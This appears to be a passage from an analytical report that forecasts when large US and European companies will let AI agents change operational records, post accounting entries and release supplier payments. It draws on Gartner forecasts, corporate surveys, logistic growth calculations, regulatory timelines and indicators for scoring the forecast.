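| November 24, 2026 | Wells Fargo's new terms took effect | Speed: the bank has less to lose from customers' agents |
| From December 2026, no end date | California examines banks' liability terms | Slow: banks facing more losses would block more agents |
| Early 2027 | First full-year audits under the PCAOB's amended evidence rules | Speed: clearer rules for testing an agent's entries in bulk |
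| Early 2027 | UK-listed companies' boards first report on whether material controls worked | Slow: boards will want proof before loosening approvals |
| No date set | SEC staff issue reminders on AI in financial reporting | Speed, slightly: companies learn which questions to answer |
| No date set | SEC decides on the $2 billion threshold | Speed, if adopted: fewer companies need an outside audit of controls |
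| No date set | US banking agencies request information on agentic AI | Slow at first: banks may wait for the result |
| No date set | PCAOB decides whether to write a standard on AI | Slow until auditors know what evidence will be enough |
| December 2, 2027 | EU AI Act duties begin for listed high-risk uses | Slow for consumer credit and staffing; no direct effect on supplier payments |
| August 2, 2028 | EU AI Act duties begin for AI in regulated products | Slow for agents in machinery or medical devices; no direct effect on finance |

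## Published forecasts and how they are faring

Gartner regularly publishes forecasts of how many companies will do what the rules allow. Each forecast below has a percentage and a date, but Gartner doesn't give the forecast a probability or name the data that would show whether it came true.

| Due | Forecast | Published | Permission level it seems to imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | "Forty percent of enterprise applications will be integrated with task-specific AI agents" | August 2025 | Execute within limits, judging by Gartner's example |
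| End of 2027 | "Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled" | June 2025 | None |
| 2028 | Agentic AI autonomously makes "at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions" | June 2025 | Execute within limits |
| 2028 | "33% of enterprise software applications will include agentic AI" | June 2025 | Any |
| 2028 | "At least 80% of governments will deploy AI agents to automate routine decision-making" | March 2026 | Execute with approval or within limits |
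| 2028 | "Over half of all enterprises will stop paying for assistive intelligence" and favor platforms that act | April 2026 | Execute within limits |

Read literally, all but the last of these forecasts could come true without an agent changing any official record, because an agent can make a decision that a clerk then enters. "By 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year. The probabilities below are judgments and assume it means the end.

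### The forecast due this month

When Gartner (2025) made the forecast for the end of 2026, it estimated that less than 5 percent of applications had task-specific agents. Its example agent scans network traffic and system logs for signs of an attack and then starts a response, which is "execute within limits" in an operational system. Many features sold as agents do much less, and Gartner complains that people call simple assistants agents. Further down the same release, the forecast becomes "up to 40%", which would still be true if the share stayed at 5 percent.

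To settle the forecast, someone would have to list the business applications on sale and check what the agent in each one can do. Gartner or the companies that run software marketplaces could do this, but the answer would depend on whether they counted applications or users. For example, a market might have 1,000 applications, with the 100 largest having 80 percent of the users. If 90 of those 100 and 200 of the other 900 include an agent, 29 percent of applications have one, but those applications have about 76 percent of the users.

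Gartner's related forecast that coding agents will make 20 percent of public commits by the end of 2026 is easier to check. In *가트너 2027 기술 트렌드 10개, 넷은 AI 에이전트 관리 기술*, Lee (2026) compares it with a count by the tracker Amplifying, which found signs of an agent in 19.4 percent of public pull requests in August. Lee doesn't count the forecast as met, because a commit is one saved change to code, while a pull request asks a project to accept one or more commits. If agents' pull requests contained twice as many commits as people's, agents would have made about a third of the commits. The forecast also seems to come from a list that Gartner published in October, only ten weeks before the deadline. Since a pull request normally waits for someone to accept it, even a correct forecast would be evidence of agents working with approval.

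The application forecast has perhaps a 60 percent chance of coming true if any feature sold as an agent counts. The chance is closer to 10 percent if the agent has to finish the job by itself, as in Gartner's security example. If the forecast does come true, that would mostly show that vendors had shipped the features.

### The forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Two months before its August forecast for applications, Gartner (2025) predicted that 33 percent of applications would include agentic AI by 2028. If task-specific agents count as agentic AI, the August forecast implies that the share will pass 33 percent about two years earlier. Gartner may define the two terms differently, or it may have revised its view. The 33 percent forecast is very likely to come true by vendors' own labels (about 90 percent probability), but this is much less certain by Gartner's standards, since Gartner estimated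 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were "real".

The forecast that agents will make 15 percent of work decisions can't be checked until someone defines what counts as a decision. In an office where 100 people each make 50 decisions a day, an agent could reach 15 percent by choosing which team should see each of 900 incoming emails. It would need only read access to do this. Researchers could ask a sample of companies to log decisions of an agreed kind, such as whether to pay an invoice. The closest existing figure is Forrester's 11 percent of core finance workflows that ran with minimal human input in early 2026, but one workflow may contain dozens of decisions.

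Only Gartner's cancellation forecast points toward slower adoption. Gartner attributes the cancellations to rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls, but doesn't specify which projects count. If companies had 1,000 projects under way in June 2025 and cancel 450 of them by the end of 2027, the rate is 45 percent. If they also start 4,000 more and cancel 600 of those, the overall rate is 21 percent. By the overall rate, the forecast would be false, and companies would have 3,950 projects left, up from 1,000.

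Many AI projects seem to deserve cancelling. *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a Gartner survey of 2,002 chief information officers and other technology executives, conducted from May to July 2026, which put an AI use case's chance of success at one in five. But only 31 percent had rules for stopping a pilot, and 17 percent had rules for abandoning low-value AI in live use, so weak projects may survive for years. The forecast has about an even chance of coming true if it covers only projects that existed in June 2025, and perhaps a one in four chance if it covers all those started by the end of 2027. Gartner described most projects at the time of the forecast as early experiments, so cancelling them would be weak evidence that companies were withdrawing write access.

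Whether the Gartner (2026) forecast for governments comes true again depends more on definitions than on the technology. If "governments" means the 193 member states of the United Nations, 80 percent is 155 countries, and one agent in a single tax office might be enough for a country to count. Under that definition, the forecast has about an 85 percent chance of coming true, and the UN could add the question to its regular survey of online government services. The forecast would be much less likely to come true if every city council counted as a government.

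Gartner also predicts that by 2029, 70 percent of government agencies will require a "human in the loop" for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. Despite its wording, this requirement appears looser than execute with approval, because Gartner describes those humans as keeping authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases. An agent could still renew an ordinary parking permit without anyone approving it.

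The forecast from April 2026 comes closest to measuring write access. Gartner (2026) distinguishes copilots, which assist a person, from platforms with "delegated authority to trigger actions across enterprise systems" under set policies. It expects disruption first in work that needs many approvals and depends on timing. Customer refunds and urgent stock orders fit that description better than supplier payments, which need approvals but can usually wait a day.

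This forecast will almost certainly fail if taken literally, because a company can buy a platform that takes actions and still keep paying for its copilots. There is roughly an even chance of a weaker version coming true, in which over half of large companies let an agent act within limits somewhere in their operational systems by the end of 2028. A survey of software buyers could test the literal version, but testing the weaker one would require asking what agents are permitted to do.

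Gartner (2026) also expects more than 10 billion agents acting for citizens to "clog public services" by the end of 2030 as they submit applications, claims and transactions. This could happen even if governments give their own agents little authority.

### What companies expect of themselves

Goods companies expect to give agents more authority. In May 2026, PYMNTS found that two thirds of those surveyed named semi-autonomous AI with human oversight as their main five-year goal, and none named full autonomy. Of the 20 wholesalers, which at the time would let agents only look up information, 17 hope to move up at least two permission levels by 2031. That goal doesn't show how far they will have moved by 2028.

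Financial firms are more optimistic. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked financial firms, AI vendors and regulators which kinds of AI had already been meaningfully achieved and which would be by 2030. Across all three groups, 24 percent said agentic AI had already been achieved, and 81 percent said it would be by 2030. (The report's summary wrongly attributes the 81 percent to financial firms alone.) The shares were 30 and 90 percent among financial firms, and 9 and 65 percent among regulators. A logistic curve through the financial firms' two figures reaches 73 percent at the end of 2028.

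That curve covers agents at any permission level. Some respondents also evidently interpreted "achieved" loosely, since eight percent of the firms said that artificial general intelligence, which the report defines as parity with humans across all tasks, had already been achieved.

Expectations about IT work are more relevant to write access in operational systems. Gartner (2025) surveyed more than 700 CIOs in July 2025, and they expected AI alone to do 25 percent of IT work by 2030, with people using AI to do the rest. AI could hardly do a quarter of IT work alone without changing live systems. But the 25 percent is a share of work rather than of companies, so the forecast could still hold if nearly every company gave an agent some unsupervised authority.

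Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17 percent of organizations had deployed agents and more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. The survey probably dates from mid-2025, so the two years would end in mid-2027.

Companies' past plans for robotic process automation give a rough idea of how much to discount forecasts for agents. Deloitte's 2017 survey implied that adoption would rise from 53 to 72 percent of organizations within two years, but it had reached only 58 percent in 2019. That was about a quarter of the planned increase, or nearly half if the starting share was the restated 49 percent. The same discount would put agent adoption at 28 to 37 percent of organizations in mid-2027 instead of 60 percent. However, Deloitte's respondents differed from year to year, and a broad definition of agents could outweigh any discount. In PYMNTS's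 November 2026 index, 89 percent of large US companies already used agents somewhere.

### Slow absorption or a compressed lag

People who expect very different dates often agree about how good the models are. They disagree about whether ability sets the pace of adoption.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organizations will adopt AI slowly. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, and getting organizations to use them well. The last step depends on how quickly people and institutions can change, so a better model does little to shorten it. They expect the process to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they think a growing part of human work will be controlling AI.

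Recent surveys offer some support for this. The Cambridge Centre found that poor data and a shortage of skilled staff were among the main obstacles to AI in finance, as in its 2020 survey. Forty-nine percent of traditional institutions complained about data, compared with 34 percent of financial technology companies. Gibson reports that just 4 percent of CIOs had explicit plans to redesign jobs around people working with agents. In another survey, Gartner found that 22 percent of organizations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach.

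*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, describes a much shorter lag. In the scenario, AI systems speed up AI research, cheap AI remote workers reach the market in mid-2027, and superhuman systems are working in the economy during 2028. Companies and governments hand over authority partly because they fear falling behind rivals that do. A capable enough agent could also do some of the slow adoption work, such as cleaning up supplier records or writing the tests an auditor wants.

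Competition could shorten the lag even without superhuman AI. The Cambridge Centre warns that if a few firms come to dominate finance, those that build agents late may be stuck at a disadvantage. PYMNTS reports that companies whose agents can act autonomously had automated up to 95 percent of their work on accounts receivable, the money customers owe them, compared with 38 percent at other companies. The 95 percent is a maximum, so it overstates how automated the first group typically is, and companies that were already highly automated may have been the first to buy agents. The figures also cover collecting money, which is less risky than paying it out.

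Neither work gives a figure for write access in 2028, but each implies a rough one for payments. If slow absorption is right, most large companies will still have a person approve each supplier payment. Starting with 4 percent of these companies letting agents pay suppliers within limits at the end of 2026, a growth rate of 0.2 a year would bring the share to about 6 percent at the end of 2028. If the compressed-lag view is right, the share might be half or more by then. Reaching half in two years would require a growth rate of about 1.6 a year, three times the rate for AI of any kind among EU firms.

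The case for a short lag is weakest in accounts payable, where a company gains little by moving first. In the earlier example, approving all 10,000 payments costs $5,000 a month at a company that pays its suppliers $50 million. Saving that sum will not let a rival drive the company out of business. A software company whose competitors release features twice as fast has a much stronger reason to loosen control. Experience so far fits this difference. Models improved a great deal between 2025 and 2026, but finance teams' use of agents for cash flow did not grow.

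One well-worded survey of 400 randomly selected large companies at the end of 2027 should be enough to tell the two views apart. Assuming a ceiling of 100 percent, the slow path reaches about 5 percent of large companies by then, and the fast path about 17 percent. The survey's margin of error at those levels would be 2 to 4 points.

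## A worked estimate: how soon, at each permission level

Surveys, usage data and past adoption curves together supply enough numbers to put dates on four questions. Each question is about US and European companies with over $1 billion in revenue, and asks when half of them will let at least one of their own agents:

- (a) change operational records with approval;
- (b) change operational records within limits;
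- (c) post accounting entries within limits;
- (d) release payments to outside parties within limits.

Operational records here include customer details, orders, stock, and the code and settings of live software. Pilots don't count. For (c) and (d), the limit must be at least $1,000 per item, to exclude companies that only let an agent make small payments such as parking fees. A company that qualifies for (b) also counts for (a).

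The resulting dates are judgments, but a reader who disagrees with an input can change it and recalculate.

### Where the inputs come from

The last column applies the logistic formula, counting from the end of 2026 and leaving out accidents, new rules and other events.

| Question | Starting share | Growth rate per year | Ceiling | Years until half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Operational records, with approval | 45% | 0.5 | 95% | 0.4 |
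| (b) Operational records, within limits | 30% | 0.5 | 90% | 1.8 |
| (c) Accounting entries, within limits | 5% | 0.4 | 80% | 8.0 |
| (d) Payments, within limits | 2% | 0.3 | 70% | 14.8 |

The starting shares for operational records come from the survey-based ranges of 25 to 60 percent with approval and 15 to 45 percent within limits. The share for (a) is 45 percent, slightly above the middle of its range, because companies this large tend to be ahead. According to KPMG, 62 percent of US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue were building, testing or deploying agents in the third quarter of 2026. Process Excellence Network's *AI agent adoption surges as businesses gain confidence in technology* reports that 89 percent of operations departments used agents a year earlier, presumably counting only companies that had agents. If that still holds, about 55 percent of these large companies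 (89 percent of 62 percent) have an agent in operations at some permission level.

For (b), the closest published measure is in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), which surveyed 204 leaders in April and May. Of these, 52 percent planned to have a person check agents' outputs but not oversee each action, down from 57 percent a quarter earlier. This can mean "execute within limits", but it can also mean that an agent reads 20 files unsupervised and then gives someone a draft. The estimate starts at 30 percent to allow for such cases.

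The earlier starting value of 4 percent for finance covered both posting entries and making payments. *Agents of Change*, a survey by the tax software company Avalara, helps to separate them. In June 2026, more than 1,500 finance leaders reported how much autonomy they give agents in each process. Agents acted alone in accounts payable at 11 percent of companies and in financial reporting and the close at 14 percent. FM magazine's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?* reports that people at these companies review only the exceptions, and that in every process, agents most commonly still make recommendations that a person must approve.

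Those percentages are too high for (c). Avalara surveyed only companies that had deployed, piloted or evaluated agents in the past year, and an agent that just matches invoices to orders could count as acting alone. If half of the autonomous agents can post entries, and a fifth of large companies have no agents in finance, the average of 12.5 percent falls to 5 percent (12.5 × 0.5 × 0.8).

The estimate for payments starts lower. Avalara reports that finance leaders are far less comfortable letting an agent release a payment than letting it review invoices. In 2025, PYMNTS found that every fully automated action at the finance departments it surveyed still needed human approval. But the share is no longer zero. Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* says some enterprises already have AI doing particular accounts payable jobs from end to end with minimal human intervention.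 The starting estimate of two percent is a guess between those findings.

### Five growth rates that disagree

Data on past technologies suggested growth rates between 0.2 and 0.5, and recent AI data give a wider range. The rates below assume a ceiling of 100 percent.

| Series | Change | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Large US companies with agents (KPMG) | 42% to 62%, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 0.81 |
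| S&P 500 companies using AI in production | 5% to 21%, 2022 to 2025 | 0.54 |
| Finance workflows that run autonomously (Forrester) | 11% to an expected 16%, 2026 to 2027 | 0.43 |
| EU companies using AI of any kind | 7.7% to 20.0%, 2021 to 2025 | 0.27 |
| Finance teams using agents for cash flow (PYMNTS) | 6% to 5%, 2025 to 2026 | −0.2 |

KPMG's series counts any company with agents, whether they release payments or summarize meetings. The series is also noisy. CIO Dive reports 11 percent for the first quarter of 2025 and 33 percent for the second. The share reached 42 percent in the third quarter and fell to 26 percent in the fourth, according to KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), before jumping to 54 percent. With 130 respondents, chance alone doesn't easily explain the drop to 26 percent. KPMG says leaders had adopted stricter definitions of an agent, which may account for some of it.

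The S&P 500 figures come from *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to grade what companies say about AI in their annual reports. Securities law prohibits materially misleading statements in these reports. The 21 percent are companies that either use AI in production and expect financial results from it, or have built it deeply into the business. Technology companies lead by a wide margin. Among banks, 8 percent had reached the production stage, and none had built AI deeply into the business.

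Forrester's figure is the only one that covers both finance and companies of the right size. Of its respondents, 98 percent work at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, though all reported between 201 and 1,000 employees, which is strangely few for that much revenue. But the increase from 11 to 16 percent is only what companies planned. With robotic process automation (RPA), companies achieved between a quarter and a half of the growth they planned. If they achieve half the planned increase here, Forrester's growth rate falls to 0.23.

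The EU figures from *The Agentic Economy* (2026) suggest that Europe may move more slowly, though they include small firms. The decline in PYMNTS's cash-flow series is only one point and probably doesn't reflect a real change.

Other forecasters face the same spread. Gupta and Kumar's *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) considers rates from 0.25, based on a McKinsey series on companies' use of AI, to about 2.1, based on Gartner's forecast for applications. For five US technology regions, it uses rates of 0.48 to 0.85, chosen by judgment.

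This estimate uses a rate of 0.5 for operational records, which is close to the S&P 500 figure and at the top of the historical range. It is below KPMG's 0.81 because getting an agent is easier than trusting it to change records. The rate for accounting entries is 0.4, slightly below Forrester's planned rate. The rate for payments is 0.3, close to RPA's rate, because banks and auditors must also accept the controls.

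### Who will never allow it

The ceilings are the least certain inputs. They are high for operational records because few executives rule out autonomy. RCPmag (2026) reports a survey by the cloud consultancy Caylent in which 98 percent of enterprise leaders would let agents change production systems autonomously under specific conditions. Fewer companies will do this than say they would under ideal conditions, so the ceiling for (b) is lower, at 90 percent.

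In finance, an agent can "execute within limits" even if a human must approve anything above some amount. In a survey of 2,386 finance professionals for Medius, which sells accounts payable software, 90 percent said there is always a threshold above which AI decisions need human approval (Bacudo 2026, *Finance teams adopt AI faster than controls, Medius says*). An outright ban would not allow this, and KPMG found in the third quarter that 49 percent of large US companies had defined high-risk situations where AI may not make autonomous decisions. The ceiling for (d) would be close to 50 percent if most of these companies count every supplier payment as high-risk, but it could be above 80 percent if they mean only large payments or new suppliers.

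Some finance departments may also never automate enough for the question to arise. SSON's *The State of Accounts Payable Market Report 2026* (2026) says most organizations still automate less than 20 percent of accounts payable work. O'Bannon's *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (2026) reports that 67 percent of finance teams run AI in accounts payable, but only 39 percent have the operating model to do so at scale. Those two figures come from 231 leaders, all at large companies, according to Basware's *From Experimentation to Execution*.

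### One calculation in full

Suppose 5 percent of companies let agents post entries today, the ceiling is 80 percent and the growth rate is 0.8. The ratio s/(K − s), which grows by a factor of e^r a year on a logistic curve, is now

0.05 / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.0667,

and when half of companies have adopted, it will be

0.50 / (0.80 − 0.50) = 1.667.

The ratio therefore has to grow by a factor of 1.667 / 0.0667 = 25, which takes

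ln(25) / 0.8 = 3.22 / 0.8 ≈ 4.0 years.

Half of companies would let agents post entries by about the end of 2030. If the starting share is 2 percent, the ratio has to grow by a factor of 65, which takes ln(65) / 0.8, or about 5.2 years.

This is the fast case because a rate of 0.8 assumes that posting rights spread as quickly as agents themselves have. At the chosen rate of 0.4, the same 25-fold growth takes 8.0 years. The next table starts from that estimate for (c) and changes one input at a time.

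| Input changed | Years until half | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (5% start, 0.4 growth, 80% ceiling) | 8.0 | – |
| Start of 2% | 10.4 | 2.4 later |
| Start of 10% | 6.1 | 1.9 earlier |
| Growth of 0.2 | 16.1 | 8.0 later |
| Growth of 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 earlier |
| Ceiling of 60% | 10.0 | 2.0 later |
| Ceiling of 95% | 7.5 | 0.6 earlier |

The estimated date depends most on the growth rate, because the calculation divides everything else by it. The ceiling on adoption has little effect unless it is close to 50 percent. If it is below 50 percent, adoption never reaches half of companies.

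The estimate for (b) depends about as much on today's share as on the growth rate. Starting at 15 percent gives 3.7 years and starting at 45 percent gives five months, while a growth rate of 0.3 gives 3.1 years and a rate of 0.8 gives 1.1 years. One good survey of today's share could therefore remove much of the uncertainty. If live software didn't count as an operational record, the starting share might be 15 percent, and the middle date would move from 2028 to 2030.

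### Accidents, liability and defaults

The incident evidence suggested a 15 percent chance, by the end of 2028, of an accident serious enough to delay unsupervised payments by a year. Questions (c) and (d) cover a longer period, and a restrictive rule could have the same effect as an accident, so their estimates use a 30 percent chance of one such event. They also use a delay of 18 months, because a regulator usually takes longer to relax a rule than a vendor takes to fix a product.

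There is a 70 percent chance of no delay and a 30 percent chance of an 18-month delay. The average is 0.30 × 18, or 5.4 months, but a planner who prepared for that average would be wrong in both cases. With the inputs for (c), half of companies adopt by around the start of 2035 without the delay, or by around the middle of 2036 with it.

Agreement on who is liable for an agent's errors could speed adoption. Contracts now vary. Avalara found that 38 percent make the vendor fully liable, 42 percent split the liability, and 17 percent leave the vendor with minimal accountability. But only 24 percent of finance leaders said contractual commitments from the vendor would increase their confidence in agents, so the effect is probably modest. A 25 percent chance of speeding adoption by 12 months gives an average gain of 3 months.

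If the two events are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

- neither happens (52.5 percent), and the date stays the same;
- only the slowing event happens (22.5 percent), and the date moves back 18 months;
- only the speeding event happens (17.5 percent), and the date moves forward 12 months;
- both happen (7.5 percent), and the date moves back 6 months.

The average is a delay of 2.4 months, which is tiny next to the uncertainty about growth.

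An event that changed the growth rate would matter far more. The most plausible one is a major ERP vendor adding a standard setting that lets agents post entries and make payments within limits, with the company's existing approval rules built in. When Avalara asked finance leaders what would raise their confidence, the most common answer, given by 27 percent, was agents that work within the permissions and controls of existing systems of record. KPMG found in late 2025 that 72 percent of large US companies planned to deploy agents from trusted technology providers, so many would probably get the setting from a supplier they already use.

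Suppose this happens at the end of 2028 and raises the growth rate to 0.8. For payments, the ratio has to grow by a factor of 85, and ln(85) is 4.44. Two years at 0.3 contribute 0.6, and the remaining 3.84 takes 4.8 years at the new rate. Half of companies would then let agents pay within limits in 2033 instead of 2041. For accounting entries, the date would move from the start of 2035 to the start of 2032. A 40 percent chance of such a release seems reasonable, because vendors have the technology and a commercial reason to offer it, but they would be blamed for any losses.

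Growth may not be steady even without an identifiable event. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that when a new technology might cause a disaster, adoption should start slowly and speed up as time passes without one. If companies behave this way, a low figure for payments in 2028 would be weaker evidence of a late date than the logistic curve implies.

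### The dates

At each permission level, there is a 10 percent chance that half of companies will have adopted agents by the early date, a 50 percent chance by the middle date and a 90 percent chance by the late date. The dates combine the inputs, the events and the errors in both, with some rounding by judgment.

| Question | Early (10%) | Middle (50%) | Late (90%) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
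| (a) Operational records, with approval | Already passed | 2027 | 2029 | Agents are already in most large companies, and approval is where companies retreat after an accident. |
| (b) Operational records, within limits | 2027 | End of 2028 | 2031 | Software teams already work this way, but surveys disagree about today's share by a factor of three. |
| (c) Accounting entries, within limits | 2031 | 2034 | 2042 | Companies can correct wrong entries, but auditors need evidence that each new model works. |
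| (d) Payments, within limits | 2032 | 2038 | None | Lost money is hard to recover, and there is about a 15 percent chance that half of companies never allow it. |

Payments have no late date because there is a 15 percent chance that they never reach half, which leaves at most 85 percent for all future years. The middle date for payments, 2038, is also unlikely to be close to the truth because it falls between two peaks in the forecast. About 40 percent of the probability is centered on 2033, for the case where a vendor releases a standard setting, and 45 percent is centered on 2041, for the case where none does.

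European companies will probably adopt AI agents in finance later than American ones. Forrester found that 19 percent of finance teams in North America had autonomous AI, compared with 15 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. At a growth rate of 0.4, with a ceiling of 80 percent, that difference amounts to a lag of about nine months. The gap should be wider for payments because EU law requires strong customer authentication unless an exemption applies.

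The finance dates are based on the assumption that AI ability no longer holds back small, routine payments, so better models help mainly by producing evidence and controls sooner. The dates may therefore look late at a time when AI systems are proving famous theorems. For anyone who expects models to soon produce the evidence and controls themselves, a growth rate of 0.8 or more from the start is a better fit. That brings the middle date for (c) to about 2031 and for (d) to mid-2032.

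### Unrestricted payment authority

Unrestricted payment authority needs a separate estimate because there is no reliable starting share to put into the growth formula. Between 0 and 1 percent of companies have an agent with this authority today, and those companies are more likely to have misconfigured the agent than to have chosen to break segregation of duties. The chance that half of the companies covered by this estimate will grant such authority by 2040 is perhaps 2 percent.

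Limits and approval requirements can still become so loose that they hardly matter. In the Medius survey, 45 percent said their teams often act on AI recommendations without human intervention, even though twice as many said a threshold for human approval always exists. A forecaster worried about large losses should therefore track the size of the limits as well as how many companies have them.

### Eight signs to watch

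Reaching the threshold for any sign below would justify changing an input. Raising the growth rate for (c) from 0.4 to 0.5 moves its date about 1.6 years earlier, and lowering the rate to 0.3 moves the date about 2.7 years later.

| Sign and latest value | Threshold | Source | Change to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance teams using agents for cash flow: 5% | 10% or more in late 2027 | PYMNTS, yearly | (c) and (d) earlier: add 0.1 to growth |
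| Finance workflows that run autonomously: 11% | Below 13% in early 2027 | Forrester, if repeated | (c) later: subtract 0.1 from growth |
| Companies where agents act alone in accounts payable: 11% | 20% or more in mid-2027 | Avalara, if repeated | (c) earlier: add 0.1 to growth |
| Large US companies that validate outputs but not each action: 52% | 65% or more for two quarters in a row | KPMG, quarterly | (b) about a year earlier: add 10 points to the start |
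| S&P 500 companies using AI in production: 21% | Below 25% in reports for 2026 | Annual reports, graded as Yu and colleagues did | (a) and (b) later: subtract 0.1 from growth |
| Time to pause AI use after a cost overrun: several business days or more at most organizations | Under one day at most organizations | Deloitte, if repeated | (d) earlier: add 5 points to the ceiling |
| Payments within limits as a standard ERP setting | Released by SAP, Oracle or Microsoft | Vendors' documentation | (d) up to eight years earlier, (c) about three |
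| Accident with a shared cause | Ten or more companies lose money for good, and a regulator or vendor restores approvals | Securities filings and incident databases | (b), (c) and (d) later by 12 to 18 months |

The pause time comes from Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026). The question was about spending on AI itself, but the answers give an idea of how fast a finance department could stop an agent that was paying the wrong people. A company with 10,000 payments a month makes nearly 500 each working day, so if pausing the agent took three days, about 1,400 more payments could go out.

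No single reading should move a forecast date far. KPMG's series fell by 16 points in one quarter and more than doubled in the next, so its threshold requires two quarters. The vendor release is the exception because it is a public fact rather than a survey estimate, and it changes the growth rate if customers use the setting.

### Scoring the forecast

Waiting until 2038 to find out whether a forecast was any good would be useless, so the estimate also needs predictions for an earlier date. With the inputs above, the shares at the end of 2028 should be:

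- (a) 67 percent, with an 80 percent chance of falling between 45 and 85;
- (b) 52 percent, between 30 and 70;
- (c) 10 percent, between 4 and 20;
- (d) 4 percent, between 1 and 10.

A survey of 400 randomly chosen large companies could test all four, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for (b) and 2 for (d). Each company would have to describe its most permissive agent in each type of system.

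Forecasts with a probability can be scored with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so question (b) is not a useful test at the end of 2028, when its probability is about 50 percent. A more revealing test is whether, by then, at least 20 percent of large US companies will let an agent release supplier payments of $1,000 or more without approval. The inputs imply a probability of about 4 percent, which scores 0.0016 if it doesn't happen and 0.92 if it does.

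The four questions depend on many of the same causes, so getting all of them right would be weaker evidence of skill than getting four independent questions right. A fairer test is to compare the forecast with two simple baselines, one that keeps every share at its 2026 level and one that applies KPMG's growth rate of 0.8 to every share. If either baseline is closer to the 2028 survey, its growth rate is the better starting point for the next forecast.
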